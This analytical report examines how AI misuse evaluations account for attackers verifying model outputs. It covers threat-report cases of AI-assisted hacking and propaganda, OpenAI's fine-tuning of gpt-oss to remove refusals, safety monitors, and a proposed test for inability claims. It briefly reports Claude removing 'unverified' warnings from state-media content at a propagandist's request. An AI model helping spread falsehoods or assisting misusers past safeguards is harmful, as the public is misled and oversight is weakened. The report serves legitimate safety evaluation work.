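Of the two errors, a bad login is easier to catch, because the system rejects it immediately and the attacker loses little. The system gives no such signal when a supposedly secret document is already public, so the attacker has to run a search or ask someone who knows the subject. An intruder can therefore still have a verification gap after getting in.

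In two examples from Anthropic, the human operators spent between 2 and 20 minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude between one and six hours. This saves a lot of time for people who know what to look for, but a novice reviewing the same reports might approve many more false ones.

Anthropic does not report how many of Claude's claims were true or false, so the error rate is unknown. It also does not describe the operators asking a model to judge the claims. Claude did test login details, but the target system's response showed whether they worked. The campaign shows that a well-resourced group could break into some targets with an unreliable model, but not how well an AI judge would have caught the model's errors.

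### Whether misusers ask models to check outputs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of its cyber cases, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, came close to using AI as a verifier. The hacktivist ran a group of AI agents whose jobs included "vetting findings from different AI models".

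Anthropic's account does not explain how this vetting worked or how often it was right. The hacktivist gained access to at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, but also used Claude to build tools and a test set-up, so we can't attribute this access to the vetting. The case does show that at least one misuser has used this kind of vetting.

Other attackers relied on practical tests. A Chinese-speaking espionage group, two of whose members were undergraduates, had AI agents look for flaws in security products and test them on copies in its own lab. A Russian-speaking criminal's system retested whether its agents' findings gave working access before including them in a report. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, tested what they had stolen before using or selling it.

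These attackers had little reason to ask a model for an opinion when a test was more reliable. We can therefore infer little from their behaviour about what misusers would do in a field without easy tests, where an AI judge would be more attractive. The espionage group's lab also shows that real attackers practise on copies, so the alarm on a live target protects it less than the one-attempt assumption suggests.

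Anthropic's report includes a clearer example of an LLM judge, though it involves propaganda rather than cyber misuse. The operator of a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic scored staff articles against criteria that included political loyalty, and used Claude to recommend which employees to keep. Claude was judging how useful people's work was to the operation, a judgment that can't be checked against a set of correct answers.

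In a separate case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings. A verifier that detects falsehoods doesn't help someone who doesn't mind publishing them. A propagandist needs to know whether the material will persuade people, and they find that out only after publishing it. Most of the influence content Anthropic discovered attracted little or no genuine engagement.

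Anthropic reports that some cyber operations in 2026 ran for hours or days with minimal human input, although people still reviewed the results. This suggests that false claims by the models had become less of an obstacle than they were for GTG-1002. Better models or more automatic testing could explain the change, but the case descriptions don't distinguish between these explanations.

### What a provider can see

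Threat reports describe only the misuse that a provider detects and chooses to publish. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found, and are not typical. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is much larger but still excludes everyone the company didn't catch. An evaluator cannot learn from either source what share of misusers check outputs with AI, or how many give up because they can't tell which outputs are right.

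The provider also has an interest in how its account is received, because reporting a disrupted attack advertises both its safeguards and the power of its model. Outsiders can sometimes confirm parts of the account, as investigators did with the identities of people behind the radio operation, but they usually can't inspect the conversations.

It is particularly easy to miss when a misuser checks outputs with a second model. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it would not have seen an operator paste Claude's findings into another company's model or an open model on their own computer. Anthropic might see someone ask Claude to check another model's work, but that could look like an ordinary request for a review. Finding only one vetting case among the cyber operations is therefore very weak evidence that misusers rarely use AI to check outputs.

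## How evaluators set the budget and which verifier they should assume

Threat reports contain little information about how misusers check outputs, so evaluators have to make an assumption about it when they test a model. Few write that assumption down. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on new models with STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues. None of the reports had a well-developed account of elicitation, meaning what the evaluators did to bring out a model's abilities. Readers may therefore be unable to tell how many attempts the model had or how the evaluators chose among them.

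### A human expert as the verifier

METR set no number of attempts in its 2024 guidelines, but it did address checking. It asked evaluators to fix any failure that a little more work would remove, such as an agent submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left, or else to count the run as a success. Evaluators also had to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Someone who knows that an AI judge would help a great deal could not honestly declare this without testing one. METR also warned that an occasional success on a very hard task may be a lucky guess. Evaluators would treat that as a flaw in the test, but a misuser with a good verifier can use a lucky guess like any other right answer.

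Phuong and colleagues of Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), put a human expert in the verifier's place. They used their "expert best-of-N" method on stages of a task that the model never got through. Each time the model had to act, they drew N possible actions and sorted them by how probable the model made each one. An expert then took the first action that looked like progress. Taking the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. To estimate the model's chance of succeeding without the expert, the evaluator multiplies together, for all the steps,

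1/(i(i + 1))

The formula is meant to remove the expert's help from the estimate, but it removes too much. Each step halves the estimate even when the model's first choice is right, so ten trivial steps divide it by 1,024. Researchers who later tried the method on ten small tasks, with ten options at each step, got an estimate of 0.4% for a task that the model completed in 96% of runs. Their estimates improved when the expert instead counted how many of the ten options would make progress. This gave 98% for the same task, though only 24% for another that the model completed in 58% of runs. A low expert best-of-N figure is therefore no evidence that a model can't do a task.

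Choosing among samples at every step can help a user far more than choosing among finished answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right about 68% of the time, so it completes all ten about 2% of the time. The earlier judge, which accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, raises the success rate to 15.5% if it is used only on finished answers. If it is equally accurate on every step, and its mistakes on different steps are unrelated, each accepted step is right 95% of the time and the whole task succeeds 60% of the time. Those assumptions are generous, but an evaluator who tests a judge only on finished answers won't find out whether they hold.

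### What OpenAI credits to an attacker

OpenAI tried step-by-step selection before it released gpt-oss, a 2025 model that anyone can download and run. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking.

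In the hacking tests, the gpt-oss evaluators drew k possible next actions at each step and had the model choose the best. This improved results by at most four percentage points, so gpt-oss either judged its own options poorly or seldom produced a good one. In the biology tests, they took the most common of k answers, which made no difference. Taking the most common answer can't find a correct answer that is rare, so the result doesn't show what a judge would have found.

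Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have improved the model's performance by having an LLM judge choose among finished attempts, or by combining the model with others. The attacker they assume can afford to retrain a large model but never uses another model to check its outputs, which would cost almost nothing by comparison.

They did consider a large number of attempts at hacking. They fitted their results to a modified version of the usual formula:

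pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The exponent α allows for attempts that repeat each other's failures. If α were 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would count as only about 19 independent ones. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of a professional-level set, which extrapolates far beyond the 12 attempts for which they calculated confidence intervals. They think well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts on a copy of the target, but that the number would probably deter anyone who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

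OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a much more capable model. Its text on biology gives no number of attempts and mentions no selection among them by a person or a model. Astra scored 41.36% on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, equivalent to 44⅔ correct answers. If each answer is simply right or wrong, choosing one answer per question would give a whole number, while averaging over three attempts could give thirds. Such an average estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, so OpenAI seems to credit the user with one attempt.

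OpenAI corrects for refusals, but not for a user who asks many times and keeps the best answer. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. The company calls all its results a lower bound and says longer runs and different supporting software could raise them.

The cyber tests are more generous. On one benchmark, OpenAI combined the progress from five attempts and gave full credit if any of them took control of the target program. On another, it reported results for one attempt and for the best of four, and Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges with four attempts. AI judges graded the model's work in some of the tests, but they did not help an attacker choose among attempts. OpenAI also allowed repeated attempts when it tested Astra's refusals, and the model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all n attacks.

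An evaluator could defend this difference between fields by arguing that a hacker can see when an attempt has worked and a novice in biology can't. The card doesn't make that argument, and the refusal tests don't fit it well. OpenAI's own scoring identified the harmful answer in those tests, so using that budget assumes an attacker who would recognise it too.

In 2025, OpenAI also ran its biology tests for GPT-5 on gpt-5-thinking-pro, because parallel computation can raise scores on some evaluations. This assumes the user benefits from whatever selection the product does by itself, which seems a sensible minimum.

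| Evaluation | Attempts | Who or what selects | AI verifier credited to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's guidelines | Not stated | Not stated, apart from the agent's checks on its own work | Not stated |
| Phuong and colleagues, expert best-of-N | N possible actions per step | A human expert | No |
| Wallace and colleagues, biology | k answers | The most common answer wins | No |
| Wallace and colleagues, hacking, by step | k possible actions per step | The tested model | Yes, the model itself |
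| Wallace and colleagues, hacking, whole attempts | 12, extrapolated to 367 | The challenge shows who has solved it | Not needed |
| OpenAI, Astra, biology | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, Astra, two cyber benchmarks | 1, 4 or 5 | Graders | Not needed |

OpenAI treats Astra as if it can help novices in biology, and claims only that the model stays below the company's next threshold, which covers helping experts with new threats and doing work that needs no human. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic, too, already treats several Claude models as a significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, so its assessment focuses on whether the models can replace or speed up expert researchers.

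The argument that a novice can't recognise a right answer is therefore no longer much use to developers of the leading models. It matters more for weaker models and open ones. Experts can check a lot without AI, so claims about what a model can't do for them should start from a larger budget. Some of OpenAI's tests for experts also ask the model to predict laboratory measurements. A user can average several predictions without knowing which is best, and this often improves accuracy, but the card doesn't mention whether anyone tried it.

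### Which model to assume as the verifier

An evaluator who assumes the misuser has an AI verifier still has to choose which one. The tested model is the obvious choice because the misuser already has it, but a better verifier is often available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. An evaluator who assumed that Opus 5 had to check its own work could have underestimated the misuser.

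Evaluators have good reason to assume that a misuser can use the strongest judge on the market. A verdict costs little to buy, customers of one provider can easily sign up with another, and outside judges usually did better than self-checking in Lu and colleagues' comparison. This assumption also fits the requirement that evaluators outdo attackers. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators can gain an advantage by using versions of a model without safety training, provided that attackers can't steal them. Such a version could serve as the judge in a test, and ordinary users of that provider's models should not be able to get better verdicts.

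But the strongest judge may refuse to check a misuser's plan. The misuser has to show the plan to the judge, so a safeguard that looks for dangerous content has about as much to detect as it would in a request to write the plan. OpenAI's monitors restrict troubleshooting of some dual-use laboratory work, and the company expects that an attacker would need this kind of tailored help repeatedly. Each draft an attacker submits gives the monitors another chance to detect the misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Test results for Mythos as a judge could therefore describe a verifier that most misusers can't access.

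This objection is fair, but it changes the claim from "the model cannot help a novice" to "the model cannot help a novice as long as other companies' safeguards hold". The developer making the claim can't properly test those safeguards or see when they fail. The objection also doesn't apply to open-weight models, which run on the user's own machine. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while keeping its other abilities. Evaluators should therefore assume that the misuser has a verifier at least as good as the best open-weight model with its refusals removed.

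Such a judge may be weaker than the model it checks. It can still be useful, as Gemini 2.5 Flash was for checking GPT-5.5's attempts, but the evaluator has to measure the judge's error rates on the tested model's own answers.

Rates measured on one kind of task may also mislead on another. In a test that OpenAI has now retired, models saw five candidate proteins and had to identify any that had bound to the target in the laboratory. Only one had, but the models weren't told how many to choose. Astra scored 0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.6%, while picking one of the five at random would have scored 20%. The test was deliberately hard, since all five candidates had already passed a standard software check, and Astra may have failed by choosing too many or too few. Even so, Astra was no help in choosing among these designs, although it is excellent at finding faults in software. On a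 different design task, its predictions for new candidates had a correlation of 0.53 with the measurements, but it had 5,000 laboratory results to learn from, which an expert may have and a novice won't.

A misuser who can get good verdicts from a stronger model may also be able to get answers from it, in which case the tested model adds little. The evaluator should therefore give the comparison group the same verifier and measure how much the tested model adds. Testing models one at a time can miss misuse that several of them make possible together, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argue in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024).

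It seems best to measure three judges: the model being evaluated, the best open-weight model without refusals, and the strongest commercial model in its publicly available form. The claim should rest on whichever judge gives the user the highest success rate. Assuming a perfect verifier would be simpler, but for a task that nobody can check easily, it would treat coverage as the user's chance of success.

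### Testing an inability claim

The procedure below is this report's own inference from the evidence. No source proposes it as a whole, and the numbers are invented.

The evaluator first has to make the claim specific enough that evidence could disprove it. This means specifying the task, the user, the judge, the number of real trials and the success rate that would count as real help. For example, a developer might claim that a novice using its model, with the best open-weight model as judge, would succeed on a single real trial less than 10% of the time.

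The evaluator then needs a harmless stand-in for the task, such as writing procedures for routine laboratory work, and experts who can decide which procedures are right. Existing tests come fairly close. TroubleshootingBench, one of the tests in OpenAI's card, has 156 questions on faults in protocols that scientists had used. But every question contains a fault and describes the failure it caused, so the test can't measure how often a judge would approve a correct procedure, or whether the judge would have caught the fault before anyone tried the protocol. The stand-in needs both right and wrong procedures, written by the model being tested.

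Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the judge accepts 130 of the 2,000 plans. Experts grade all 130 and find that 30 are right. The precision ceiling is 30/130, or 23%, and the evaluator can calculate this without knowing the judge's true-accept or false-accept rate.

The estimate also depends on how many of the rejected plans are right. Suppose the experts grade a random 300 of the 1,870 rejected plans and find 2 that are right, which suggests about 12 right plans among all the rejected ones. The model is then right 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepts 71% of right plans and 5% of wrong ones. This gives an effective sampling budget of about 12 perfectly checked attempts. Because the experts found only two right plans among the rejected ones, the true budget could easily be anywhere from 7 to 17.

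Statistical uncertainty puts the ceiling anywhere from about 17% to 31%, so a developer who set the limit at 10% has to withdraw the claim, while one who set it at a third can keep the claim for now. The true range is wider, because the plans come from only 20 tasks. If two easy tasks supplied most of the 30 right plans, the evaluator should report those two separately.

Pandit and colleagues' annotators spent about two and a half hours on each contest answer. At that rate, experts would need nearly 1,100 hours to grade 430 plans. Someone should also carry out a sample of the plans. If half of the approved plans fail in the lab, the ceiling drops to about 12%. Carrying out some of the rejected plans would show whether the experts were too strict.

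The next step is to test human participants, since a novice may ignore the judge or misuse the plan. A trial would need four groups: one with only the internet, one that also has the model, one that has the model and can consult the judge, and one in which software applies the judge and shows the participant a single chosen plan.

If 7% of novices succeed with the model alone, such a trial would need about 240 people per group, three times as many as in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Evaluators could first run a cheaper experiment in which novices choose among plans that experts have already graded, with or without the judge's verdicts. Each person could make many choices in a day, and since everyone would see the same plans, differences in how well people question a model couldn't affect the result.

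If the claim holds up, the evaluator should state what would invalidate it. The most likely cause is a better judge. At the same true-accept rate, the ceiling reaches a third once the false-accept rate falls from 5% to about 3%, and a single new model could easily achieve that. The evaluator can keep the 2,000 plans and run each new judge on them, so that experts have to grade only the accepted plans they haven't already seen. The plans must stay private, or later models may learn the answers in training.

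Evaluators need a new set of plans for each new version of the tested model. The claim also expires if real trials become cheaper, because the user can then run more of them. With three trials instead of one, the user's chance of success rises from 23% to 54% if failures are independent. If the claim relies on another provider's safeguards, it expires when those change or someone steals the model.

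A fixed expiry date is still worth having even if none of these things seems to have happened. Barnett and Thiergart point out that better elicitation methods can raise several abilities at once and without warning, and an evaluator may not hear of a new method until after attackers have started using it.
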